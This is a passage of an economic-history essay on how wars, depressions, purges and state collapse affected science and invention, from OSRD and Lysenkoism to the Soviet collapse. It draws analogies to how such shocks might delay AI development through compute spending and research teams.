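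*Human-Capital Shocks and Innovation* (Repetto, Cipullo and colleagues) measures the longer-term effect of soldiers' deaths by comparing British parishes that lost many with those that lost few, using patents from 1895 to 1979. A 10% increase in deaths reduced the chance that a parish produced any patent by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the chance of a breakthrough patent by three times as much. Fewer people became inventors, and existing inventors produced less, particularly in complex fields near the frontier. Inventors who moved or collaborated with others made up for only part of the loss.

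War also took up the time of scientists who survived. The French mathematician Émile Borel spent two years organising his country's scientific mobilisation. When he applied to join the Academy of Sciences in 1919, a reviewer who had reported on his work in 1912 needed to add only a few words about the period up to July 1914 (Aubin, 2018, *Science Leaders Under Fire*). A later group of French mathematicians, who published together as Bourbaki, complained that the war had killed the people who should have taught them. Historians have since questioned how backward French mathematics was between the wars, so the group's memories may exaggerate the damage.

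### The American wartime research office

In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to create a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later the government made the committee part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how OSRD paid universities and companies to do research instead of building its own laboratories, which was a radical idea at the time. Its scientists chose projects together with military officers, and contractors often started work weeks or months before signing a contract. When nobody knew which approach would succeed, OSRD often paid for several at once.

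OSRD's spending rose from $6.2 million in its first year to $142.5 million two years later, and eventually reached $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, the agency's work had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists.

The US Office of Scientific Research and Development supported radar, mass production of penicillin, fuzes that set off shells near their targets, and early research on the atomic bomb. It produced nearly 8,000 inventions but only about 2,500 scientific articles, because it mostly avoided basic research. Its director, Vannevar Bush, judged projects mainly by whether they would help win the war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought the rockets would only be ready for a later war.

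The hurried search for malaria drugs had mixed results. OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds, but the drug that protected soldiers was atabrine, which German chemists had developed before the war. The best new drug, chloroquine, came too late for the fighting but later became a very important treatment.

Meanwhile, the United States trained fewer scientists. In his 1945 report *Science, The Endless Frontier*, Bush estimated that the war had kept about 150,000 students from earning science and technology degrees.

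*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) found that OSRD's wartime contracts helped create clusters of high-technology companies, inventors and jobs, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. The clusters probably lasted because inventors and companies attract others to the same place. Some of those inventors and companies might otherwise have worked elsewhere in the United States, which makes it harder to say how much the whole country gained.

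Comparing subjects avoids this problem. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025) summarises a study of OSRD's medical branch, which cost only about $400 million in today's money. In supported subjects that had received little attention before the war, publications had roughly doubled from their 1930 level by the early 1950s. In more established subjects, the increase peaked at about 40% in 1946 and then shrank. Wartime money therefore seems to have had its most lasting effects in young fields.

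### Whether mobilisation made industry more productive

American factories built about 300,000 aircraft during the war, and many economists concluded that they must have become much more efficient. The economist Alexander Field disagrees in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025). He measures total factor productivity, which is how much factories produce from a given amount of labour and capital:

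productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

Productivity in American manufacturing rose by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948. In the second period, the capital used grew by 6.75% a year, which should have added about two percentage points to annual output growth, but output grew only about 0.6 points a year faster than the extra labour can explain. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have been more than a third higher in 1948.

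Field blames the sudden switch to military products, along with shortages, hoarding and interruptions to production. Workers learned to make weapons faster, but much of what they learned applied only to products that factories soon stopped making.

His comparison of two bombers shows how productivity could fall while every product was getting cheaper to make. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the older B-24, but it flew further and carried more. If each B-29 also required three times as much labour and capital, and was worth three B-24s, productivity did not change when factories switched. If it was worth only two, productivity fell by a third, even if the cost of each model fell steadily while it was in production. Nobody knows how many B-24s a B-29 was worth, because neither bomber was sold on an open market.

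For this reason Field trusts his comparison of 1941 with 1948 more than his figures for the war itself. He counts 1941 as a year of peace because only about 5% of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by that December. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023) estimates an even steeper fall during the war, of 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. In *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (2008), Field found that productivity across the private economy outside farming also grew more slowly than in the periods before or after.

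Robert Gordon, another economist, takes the opposite view. Nintil's *Was World War II good for growth* quotes him as calling the war perhaps the most important contributor to America's rapid mid-century productivity growth. There is good evidence that wartime demand made individual production lines more efficient. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) studied aircraft plants whose orders rose because military strategy had changed, rather than because the plants were well run. Plants that were already near capacity became the most productive, by improving their methods, buying in more parts and reducing absenteeism.

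Ilzetzki and Field could both be right, since a plant can become better at making one aircraft while industry as a whole loses time by switching products. But 1948 is too early to judge the effects of wartime research. Computers had barely left the laboratory by then, and companies were still finding civilian uses for wartime electronics, so Field's figures are stronger evidence of a slowdown in the 1940s than of how wartime science affected later decades.

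Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, accepts most of Field's case but suggests that success in the war made engineers more confident and companies more willing to fund research. His main example is his father, a rubber chemist, who averaged 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 afterwards. Rockoff found no sign that the later patents used anything specific his father had learned in the war, and he thinks the increase was probably due mainly to the growth of his father's company.

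### Countries that fought at home

The United States is a best case for wartime research, because no enemy bombed or invaded its industrial cities. Britain had excellent scientists but fewer factories and a greater risk of attack. In 1940 it gave the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device that made compact and accurate radar possible. A new laboratory at MIT, which eventually employed more than 4,000 people, then developed much of the technology. Radar research continued, but its centre partly moved to the United States.

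Germany built the first long-range ballistic missile and some of the first jet fighters. But the Nazis had already driven out many of the country's best scientists, and Allied bombing later wrecked many of its laboratories. The armed forces also drafted researchers and had to bring thousands of them back from the front late in the war.

Japanese scientists had made important advances in radar before the war, but the army and navy ran rival programmes and shared little. After Japan surrendered, American troops destroyed the country's cyclotrons (machines for studying atomic nuclei) and the occupation authorities banned most nuclear research.

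In the Soviet Union, the German invasion first delayed nuclear research and then made it a priority. The physicist Igor Kurchatov stopped his nuclear work in 1941 to protect ships from magnetic mines. Two years later he returned to it as head of the Soviet atomic bomb project. Another physicist, Georgy Flyorov, had noticed that American and British scientists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission. They had stopped in order to slow a rival, but their silence led Flyorov to warn Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.

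### Early computing

The war both helped and hindered computing in nearly all of these ways. Inventors in several countries were already working on automatic calculators in the late 1930s, but the war brought customers who would pay for much larger machines.

The American machine ENIAC had about 18,000 electronic valves and could do 5,000 additions a second. The US Army began paying for it in 1943 because it needed tables for aiming artillery, although some of OSRD's own experts doubted that so many valves could work together reliably. The engineers finished ENIAC only after the war, and its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. A private customer probably would not have paid for such a risky machine in 1943, so large electronic computers may have arrived several years earlier because of the war.

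The war also stopped promising work. At Iowa State College, the physicist John Atanasoff had built much of an electronic machine for solving equations by 1942, but he left that year for a job with the US Navy and never finished it.

The engineer Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, a working programmable computer built from telephone relays, in Berlin in 1941. His colleague Helmut Schreyer proposed an electronic version using valves, which are far faster than relays, but officials turned him down because it would take two or three years to build and they expected to win the war sooner. An air raid destroyed the Z3 in 1943. Zuse saved a later machine, the Z4, by moving it out of Berlin, but it did not go into regular use until a Swiss university rented it in 1950.

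Britain's Colossus computer was working by early 1944, almost two years before ENIAC. The engineer Tommy Flowers built it to help break a German army cipher, and Britain had ten by the end of the war. The government then had most of them dismantled and kept the project secret until the 1970s. Flowers reportedly asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar computer, but the bank did not believe it would work, and he could not say that he had already built one.

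By contrast, the Americans showed ENIAC to the press in February 1946. That summer its engineers taught a course on computer design to visitors from other institutions, including the British scientist Maurice Wilkes, who went home and built one of the first practical modern computers. Britain still benefited from some of its secret work. The mathematician Max Newman, who had worked with Colossus, took what he knew to the University of Manchester, where engineers ran the first program stored in a computer's electronic memory in 1948. Secrecy probably did the most harm to companies and engineers who had no contact with anyone from the project.

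### What carries over to AI

Governments could increase research spending enormously in 1940 because they had been spending so little. OSRD spent between 10 and 100 times as much as the American government had previously invested in research, but even in 1942–43 this was less than 0.1% of the country's output. The atomic bomb project took about 0.4% in its most expensive year. The almost $700 billion that five American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 is more than 2% of American output. Ten times that would be over a fifth of output, so a war could not repeat the increase of the 1940s. The medical evidence also suggests that extra money would do less for a field as established as AI.

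The rubber shortage is the closest wartime parallel to losing Taiwan's chips. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes how Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber by April 1942, leaving the country with effectively no domestic source to fall back on. The government rationed petrol, largely to make existing tyres last longer, and paid for synthetic rubber factories, which met most of the country's needs within about two years. But the chemistry was already known, since German scientists had developed the main type in the late 1920s and an American oil company held a licence for it. Replacing TSMC's machines and engineers would be harder, so two years is probably close to the fastest recovery a wartime government could hope for.

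A war between the United States and China would also divide AI researchers, though the effects might differ from those after 1914. Researchers now read new papers online within hours, so an enemy could not delay papers for 500 days by stopping the post. Governments could still classify the work. The leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so other researchers have less to lose. The country that relied more on the other's best published work and openly released models would probably suffer more.

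In a future war, the strongest influence on AI might be how long officials expected the fighting to last. Vannevar Bush backed the atomic bomb because he thought it could be ready before the war ended, while German officials rejected Helmut Schreyer's computer because they expected the war to be over first. If advanced AI seemed a year away when a war began, governments would have good reason to put it ahead of almost everything else, but if it seemed ten years away, they would be more likely to move AI researchers to drones and codebreaking.

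## What economic depressions do to invention

Applications for American patents fell 37%, from 89,752 in 1929 to 56,558 in 1933, according to USPTO's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008). They did not return to their 1929 level until 1965. Yet the economist Alexander Field calls 1929 to 1941 the most technologically progressive period in the country's history. Both can be true because the Depression hurt inventors who relied on outside funding far more than companies that paid for research from their profits. AI developers in late 2026 use both outside funding and profits. If a depression halved their investment for two years, AI compute would end up about 15 months behind schedule, and further behind if spending recovered slowly.

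### Field's case for the 1930s

Field relies on total factor productivity, the same measure he used for the war. Econlib's (2011) review of his book *A Great Leap Forward* gives the simplest version of his argument. The United States employed about as many people and as much capital in 1941 as in 1929 but produced 33% to 40% more, a gain of 2.4% to 2.8% a year from better technology and organisation.

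The result depends on which years he compares. In a slump, companies keep staff and machines that they barely use, so productivity falls even though nobody has forgotten how to make anything. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, therefore compares years when business was good. He ends in 1941, when unemployment was 9.9%, because it was still 14.3% in 1937. An earlier calculation that stopped in 1937 had found productivity growth of only 1.6% a year. Two older sets of figures for the private economy outside farming, by the economists John Kendrick and Robert Solow, support his ranking:

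| Period | Yearly productivity growth, Kendrick's data | Yearly productivity growth, Solow's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 2.02% | 0.78% |
| 1929–1941 | 2.31% | 2.36% |
| 1941–1948 | 1.29% | 0.89% |

The gains reached many industries. Productivity growth at electric utilities rose from 2.51% a year in the 1920s to 5.55%. On the railways it rose from 1.63% to 2.91% because managers found better ways to organise the work, even though the companies' capital shrank after 1931.

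Companies also hired more researchers. American manufacturers employed 6,274 in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940, according to *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026). Part of the first increase probably came before the crash, but the second came during years of very high unemployment.

Productivity is an imperfect measure of invention because it also rises when companies adopt earlier inventions. Field names three main causes of the surge: factories finished switching from steam-age shafts and belts to small electric motors, companies spent more on research, and governments built roads, bridges, dams and airports. Only the research spending was mainly about new inventions. AI could follow a similar pattern in a depression, with businesses making better use of existing systems while developers take longer to build the next ones.

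Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, dispute the ranking itself. They estimate that productivity grew 1.86% a year in 1929–41, below their estimates of 1.98% for 1948–60 and 2.21% for 1960–73. Their main objection is that Kendrick's data, which Field used, missed much of the improvement in workers' education. Kendrick estimated that the quality of labour rose by about 0.3% a year between 1899 and 1941, whereas they estimate 0.8%. If labour accounts for 70% of inputs, adding the missing 0.5 points would lower estimated productivity growth by 0.35 points a year, which is most of the gap between their estimate and Field's.

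The criticism seems right about the record but doesn't resolve the puzzle. Even 1.86% is well above the 1.3% average that Bakker and colleagues find for 1899–1941, so American technology advanced quickly during the worst depression in the country's history.

### Which inventors stopped

The decline in patents during the 1930s came mostly from independent inventors. Their patents fell 41%, from 227,000 in the 1920s to 133,000 in the 1930s, while companies' patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000, according to *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022).

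Companies might have overtaken independent inventors anyway, because technology was becoming more complex and expensive. To isolate the effect of the Depression, Babina and colleagues compared counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 (71% of counties) with counties in the same state where none did. Independent patenting followed similar trends in both groups before 1930. Afterwards it fell 13% more in the counties with bank suspensions, and a gap remained for the next 70 years.

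Banks rarely lent to these inventors. Their money came mostly from wealthy local people, much as start-ups now rely on individual investors, and a bank's collapse could destroy these backers' savings and the contacts through which they found inventors. Counties where farmland lost more of its value also lost more patents. Falls in shop sales and rises in unemployment were much weaker predictors of the loss of patents, which suggests that a shortage of funding hurt inventors more than a shortage of customers.

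Young and inexperienced inventors suffered most when they worked alone, but many seem to have joined companies. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?* (2022) reports that inventors who patented both before and during the Depression were more likely to join a company if they lived in a distressed county, and that most stayed in the area. New companies' patents fell 3.4% more in distressed counties, while those of older companies rose slightly.

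The lost patents were also less valuable than average. In Chicago, which had the worst bank failures of any American city, independent patents fell by 47% in the 1930s and company patents by 9%. Later inventors cited the city's patents from that decade 34% more than those from the 1920s. Citations are a rough guide to value. One city is weak evidence, but the pattern across counties was similar.

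Two other economists, Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas, studied companies that already had research laboratories. They found that companies in counties with many bank failures produced fewer and less influential patents than companies elsewhere. The damage was concentrated in industries that needed a lot of outside capital. Invention did not collapse nationally, because many of the most important research companies were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

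Even companies with money often waited. *Innovation lessons from the 1930s* (Nicholas, 2008) points out that patent applications tended to rise and fall a year after the economy did. The chemical company DuPont was an exception. Its scientists discovered neoprene, a synthetic rubber, in April 1930, and the company raised its research budget that year although its sales fell by about 15%. Scientists were easy to hire and raw materials were cheap. By 1939 every car and aeroplane made in the United States contained neoprene parts.

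Inventors without such an employer could lose years. Chester Carlson lost his job at Bell Labs in 1933 and made his first photocopy in a rented room in 1938. More than 20 companies turned him down before a research institute agreed to help in 1944, and the first really successful office copier did not go on sale until 1959. His case shows that a good invention can go years without a backer, though the Depression cannot explain all of the delay.

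### Research after the 2008 financial crisis

The financial crisis of 2008 was much milder than the Depression, but economists have better records of what companies cut. American companies that were more exposed to the shortage of credit cut spending on research (the search for new knowledge) but largely spared development (turning existing knowledge into products). About two thirds of the reduction was in staff costs. The companies did not simply postpone the work until the following year.

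The exposed companies' patents fell by 6% to 7% over the next three to five years, a difference small enough to be chance, but citations to their patents fell by 16% to 19%, according to NBER's *Financial Stress Can Squeeze the ‘R’ Out of R&D*. Patents depend more on development spending than on research, so companies kept producing them while the ideas behind them became less influential. Counting new AI models could miss similar damage if developers kept releasing improved products but dropped the riskier research that later progress depends on.

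NBER also reports that companies may have protected development because they risked losing customers to rivals if they stopped improving their products. A company in this position would cut development only if its rivals were short of money too. Frontier AI companies have the same reason to keep going in a crisis that hits only one of them, but the reason would be weaker in a depression that hit them all.

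In *Did bank lending stifle innovation in Europe during the Great Recession?*, Peia and Romelli (2019) found that during the crises of 2008–09 and 2012, research spending grew disproportionately slowly at European companies with limited access to money in industries that relied on outside finance. In the United States, after Lehman Brothers failed, companies whose banks kept lending produced about 7% more patents than those whose banks cut lending more.

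In a downturn, a profitable company may cut capital spending but keep funding research. Google's revenue rose by about 9% in 2009, and it kept research spending roughly level at $2.8 billion. But it cut capital spending, which includes data centres, by about two thirds, from $2.4 billion to $0.8 billion. Its capital spending rose to $4 billion in 2010, partly because it bought a large office building in New York. Google could postpone data centres more easily than it could replace researchers, and it could restart construction as soon as its managers felt confident again.

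### Profits, pauses and people

Research therefore tends to survive a depression best when a company can pay for it from profits. Debt is riskier, because a borrower must keep paying interest when its revenue falls and may be unable to borrow again. Start-ups that depend on investors' money most resemble the independent inventors of the 1920s.

Governments may protect or cut research funding in a depression, but they can only protect it if people are still willing to lend to them. Finland's output fell by about a tenth in the early 1990s, but its government protected research while cutting other budgets, and the number of innovative Finnish firms grew during and just after the crisis. Spain's government cut its research budget by more than a third between 2009 and 2013, when it was struggling to borrow.

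Work that can stop and restart cheaply also loses less in a depression. AI developers save copies of a model during training, so they can pause a training run and continue from the last copy. A half-built data centre can stand empty for a year, although its owner still has to pay for the land and the loans. Unused chips, however, lose value as newer ones come out.

Teams are the hardest thing to pause because their members know which experiments failed and why. When a laboratory closes, they may find other work, as many independent inventors did in the 1930s, but they take that knowledge with them. If one company hires most of the team, the work may be delayed by only a few months, but if the members scatter or leave the field, whoever resumes the work has to rebuild what they knew.

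### AI's dependence on continued finance

AI companies now spend so much that they are hard to compare with earlier inventors. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that this is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, and that investors are watching to see when the spending will begin to earn a return.

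These four companies are more like DuPont than an independent inventor, because advertising, cloud computing and online shopping bring in money even if AI does not. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that demand for AI was also strong at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon in October. But a depression would hit their other businesses too. American advertising spending roughly halved between 1929 and 1933, and a similar fall would take away much of the income Google and Meta use to buy chips. The 2020 recession did not test this, because the largest technology companies' revenue stayed on trend.

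Some of the money for AI development is already borrowed. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and Meta sold $30 billion a month later. Companies that specialise in frontier models depend even more on outside funding. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Microsoft's accounts imply that OpenAI lost more than $11 billion from July to September 2025. A profitable developer needs outside money only to grow faster than its profits allow, but one that loses money needs it even to stay the same size.

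Long contracts would keep some projects going in a depression. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in coming years on leases, construction, energy and equipment, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item generated by software from financial data. It lists Alphabet's share as more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Such promises make it harder to halve spending quickly. They also leave less money for spending that companies can still cut, such as speculative research, and a company that cannot keep its promises may go bankrupt.

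### What halving investment would do

The amount of new compute that companies buy in a year is

new compute = spending × compute per dollar

Spending by the four largest buyers has grown about 1.7-fold a year since 2024. Suppose that this continues in normal times and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the rate at which cheaper computing has contributed to the growth of frontier training. New compute then grows about 2.4-fold a year (1.7 × 1.4). The table counts the compute bought in the last year before the depression as 1, and assumes that no old chips wear out:

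| Spending during the depression | Bought in year 1 | Bought in year 2 | Two-year total | Installed stock behind schedule by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows normally (no depression) | 2.4 | 5.7 | 8.0 | – |
| Stays at its earlier level | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 9 months |
| Falls by half for two years | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 15 months |

Halving investment would reduce the new compute bought over two years by almost four fifths, because companies would lose their expected growth in spending as well as half their earlier budget. Freezing spending alone would cause more than half of the 15-month delay. Developers' installed compute would still roughly double over the two years of the depression.

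The delay after that depends on how spending recovers. It would stay at about 15 months if spending jumped to 1.7 times its pre-crisis level in the third year, much as Google's did in 2010. If spending instead grew 1.7-fold a year from the halved level, the delay would approach two years. Suppliers could also slow the recovery, because makers of chips, memory and power equipment would probably have cancelled new factories during the slump.

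A milder fall in demand might have almost no effect at first, because when buyers are queuing, some can drop out before sales fall. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. This suggests that Microsoft was limited more by supply than by money.

A depression would also change who does the work. If OpenAI or Anthropic ran out of money, a richer company could hire many of its researchers and take over its computing contracts, much as inventive work shifted from independent inventors to large companies in the 1930s. The chips would still exist, and the data centres' owners would want somebody to use them. This would redirect AI development more than delay it, unless the richer company used the computing power to sell existing products instead.

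### Cheaper inputs, rescue and automation

A depression would make several of AI's inputs cheaper. Researchers would accept lower pay, as DuPont found, but the savings would be modest because AI companies spend more on computing than on staff. Cheaper chips would help more, and Nvidia could cut its prices a long way before losing money on each sale, since it has recently charged several times what its chips cost to make. If suppliers cut all their prices by a third, half the usual budget would buy three quarters of the usual quantity, and the delay after two years would shrink from 15 months to about a year.

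Electricity would also be easier to get. American electricity use fell by about 4% in 2009, which freed roughly 15 gigawatts on average. That is large compared with the tens of gigawatts that the world's AI data centres could draw in late 2025, though much of the freed power would be in places without the buildings or power lines to use it.

Governments might rescue AI companies, particularly if they feared that a rival country would overtake them. In 2009 the United States saved two of its three largest carmakers and gave its main medical research agency about $10 billion in extra funding. But rescuers usually attach conditions. The government made General Motors close factories and drop several brands, and an AI company might have to give up its most speculative projects or put its models to public use. Politicians would find a rescue harder to justify if voters blamed AI for unemployment.

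Unemployment lowers wages, which weakens the case for replacing workers with machines, but recessions can also push managers to make changes they had put off. The economists Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found that American employers in the areas hit hardest by the 2008 recession raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more than employers elsewhere did. They still had those higher requirements at the end of 2015, and companies in those areas had also invested more in computers. A depression could therefore bring AI developers new customers among companies that need to cut costs. It would probably do more for systems that already work than for research that needs several more years of funding.

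## What purges and state collapse do to a country's science

A purge or a collapsing state can set a country's science back for decades, but the world loses much less if the scientists can continue their work in another country. About nine in ten of the chemists the Nazis dismissed from universities found professional work abroad. After the Soviet Union collapsed, only a few percent of the researchers who left Russian science seem to have done the same. AI researchers can also emigrate, but they would have to leave behind the data centres they depend on.

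### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered Jewish civil servants, including university staff, to be dismissed. Some science departments lost more than half their scientists and others lost nobody. A decade later, Allied bombing destroyed university buildings just as unevenly. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these two shocks to compare the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings.

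Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ), compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data end. Losing star scientists did the most damage, largely because departments then hired weaker people. The colleagues who stayed were about as productive as before.

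This result may not apply fully to AI. In *The returns to physical capital*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) point out that some research needs equipment that nobody can simply buy. A chemistry department in 1950 could replace its glassware, but an AI company that lost its chips during a shortage might wait years for new ones.

### Where the dismissed chemists went

German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 chemists between 1933 and 1941, or 17% of the total. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, traced 26 of them to the United States, 26 to Britain and about 32 to other countries. The group that went to the United States was small, and only 13 of its members took out American patents, but it seems to have had a large effect.

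To measure that effect, Moser and her co-authors compared 60 fields of technology in which the émigrés held patents with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patents by American inventors grew 31% more in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and her co-authors also estimated the effect using the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which gave an increase of 71%. Both estimates shrink after adjusting for trends that had already begun, so the true effect could be smaller than either figure.

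American chemists already in these fields did not become more productive. The increase came from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) adds that patenting stayed high into the 1950s.

A country gains from another's purge only if it admits the scientists and someone employs them. The United States could have gained more than it did. Visa rules kept many refugees out, and the chemical company DuPont turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish.

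### Soviet genetics and computing

The Soviet purges did more damage to world science per scientist removed, because the victims could rarely emigrate. Soviet genetics was among the best in the world in the 1920s. Its most famous figure, Nikolai Vavilov, had collected seeds in about 50 countries to help breed better crops. His rival Trofim Lysenko denied that genes existed and promised Stalin quick increases in harvests.

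*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that the Soviet authorities shot 12 of the 52 members of the national academy of agricultural sciences between 1936 and 1938. Vavilov starved to death in prison in 1943. At least ten leading researchers from his institute were shot or died in prison, whereas Nazi Germany murdered two biologists and dismissed 39. In August 1948 Stalin approved a ban on genetics that lasted until 1964. Several thousand people lost their jobs or were demoted, and officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains of mutant organisms.

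Genetics continued elsewhere, and researchers in Britain worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, five years into the Soviet ban. The Soviet Union and allies that copied its policy, such as Bulgaria and China, suffered most of the loss.

Under Stalin, party officials planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum theory and relativity, but dropped it because physicists needed both theories to build nuclear weapons. Physics institutes later sheltered some of the first new genetics laboratories, in 1956 and 1957.

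Soviet computing fell between these two cases, because political attacks redirected it more than they stopped it. In the early 1950s Soviet newspapers attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a hostile Western ideology, but the armed forces wanted computers. *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) explains that computer specialists protected themselves by presenting their machines as mere calculators and avoiding any comparison with the brain. They continued to build computers, and Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* reports that one, an improved version of the BESM, became the fastest in Europe. But the specialists used their computers mainly for mathematical physics and gave up on modelling biology or society.

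### China's missing students

China's Cultural Revolution, a campaign that Mao Zedong began in 1966 against supposed enemies of communism, did much of its damage by closing schools and universities. Colleges admitted virtually no students from 1966 to 1969. They then admitted some on political recommendation, and normal entrance exams did not return until 1977. Meng and Zhao estimate in *The Long Shadow of the Chinese Cultural Revolution* that the upheaval interrupted the education of about 17 birth cohorts by an average of 2.9 years. People who missed more schooling had children who also completed less.

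The effects on invention were still visible more than 30 years later. Huang, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Education and Innovation*, studied Chinese companies whose chief executives had turned 18 around that time. An executive's age largely determined whether they had a chance to attend college, which makes it easier to separate the effects of education and talent. Companies led by people without degrees spent less on research and applied for 28% fewer patents (ITIF, *Fact of the Week*, 2020). The study covers managers' behavior, so it does not measure how many discoveries China missed because people never became scientists.

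In some places the damage was temporary. Bai and Wu found that counties with more deaths in the Cultural Revolution industrialised more slowly. The gap was largest in the early 1980s and later disappeared.

As in the Soviet Union, weapons research fared better. China tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970. But protection for weapons scientists was unreliable. In 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading expert on rocket materials. The prime minister, Zhou Enlai, ordered stronger protection for important scientists only after the killing.

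### The collapse of Soviet science

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a purge of scientists, but Russian science lost most of its funding. Dezhina and Graham (2002), in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*, report that Russia's federal spending on civilian science fell roughly fivefold during the 1990s. By 1998 research organisations employed only 44% as many people as in 1990. This figure understates the decline, because many researchers who stayed on the payroll earned their living elsewhere. Institutes almost stopped buying equipment so that they could keep paying salaries.

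Most of the scientists who left Russian research in 1992 and 1993 took other kinds of work in Russia. About ten did so for each one who emigrated, and only 20% to 40% of the emigrants stayed in science. So of every 100 people who left, about nine emigrated and only two to four continued as scientists abroad. These are rough estimates, since nobody kept good records, but they suggest that a collapse can drive far more scientists out of research than it moves to research jobs in other countries.

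A little money could have kept many of them in research. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's pay, to any Soviet scientist in basic research who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists who just met the publication requirement with those who just missed it, because the two groups were otherwise very similar. The grants more than doubled the number of papers that scientists near the cut-off published. They also kept people in science, particularly outside Moscow, where other jobs and grants were scarcer. In the published version of the study, Ganguli counts more than 28,000 recipients, so the basic grants cost only about $14 million.

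AI researchers would be harder to rescue this way. A mathematician can work with a salary and a library, but a researcher who trains frontier models also needs chips and electricity that cost far more than the salary.

### What émigrés add to their new country

Soviet mathematicians are the best test of whether émigrés speed up a whole field. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, identified 12,224 of them, of whom 1,051 emigrated and 336 settled in the United States. Those who went to America were exceptionally good, publishing on average 20 more papers each than American mathematicians between 1992 and 2008.

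Soviet and American mathematicians had worked apart for decades and specialised in different subjects. Soviet authors published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Borjas and Doran therefore compared Americans in subjects where the Soviet émigrés were strong with Americans in subjects where they were weak. Americans who faced more competition published less, wrote fewer outstanding papers and more often moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, so total output in the United States hardly changed.

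The émigré chemists had a better effect than the émigré mathematicians, probably because their fields had more room to grow. American universities had few open mathematics posts in the early 1990s, and 12% of new mathematics PhDs were unemployed in 1991. Chemistry in the 1930s and 1940s could draw in people new to the field, many of whom worked for companies. But some of them might otherwise have invented things outside chemistry, so the gain to the United States was probably smaller than the patent figures suggest.

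AI in late 2026 resembles mathematics in that researchers compete for a limited resource, which in AI is chips. If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers when compute is fixed, 10% more researchers would raise output by only about 5%.

### When knowledge disappears

Knowledge can survive a state's collapse even if nobody abroad has been reading it. After 1990, American mathematicians cited Soviet papers from before the collapse about 40% more than earlier trends implied. The statistician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. Before the collapse, isolation had also led researchers to duplicate work. In 1962 NASA announced the discovery of a radiation belt around the Earth that Soviet rockets had detected in 1959, even though the Soviet results were available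 in English.

The world loses more when a country loses something that existed nowhere else, such as a strain of flies or a team's unwritten skills. It also loses whatever the dead scientists and the students who were never trained would have discovered, though others may make the same discoveries later. Vavilov's colleagues saved most of his seed collection, and breeders still use it, but nobody could replace the geneticists who had died.

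AI developers can copy a trained model and its code to another continent within hours, if they are allowed to. A team's knowledge of its failed experiments is much easier to lose when the team is scattered.

### Where AI's people and computers are

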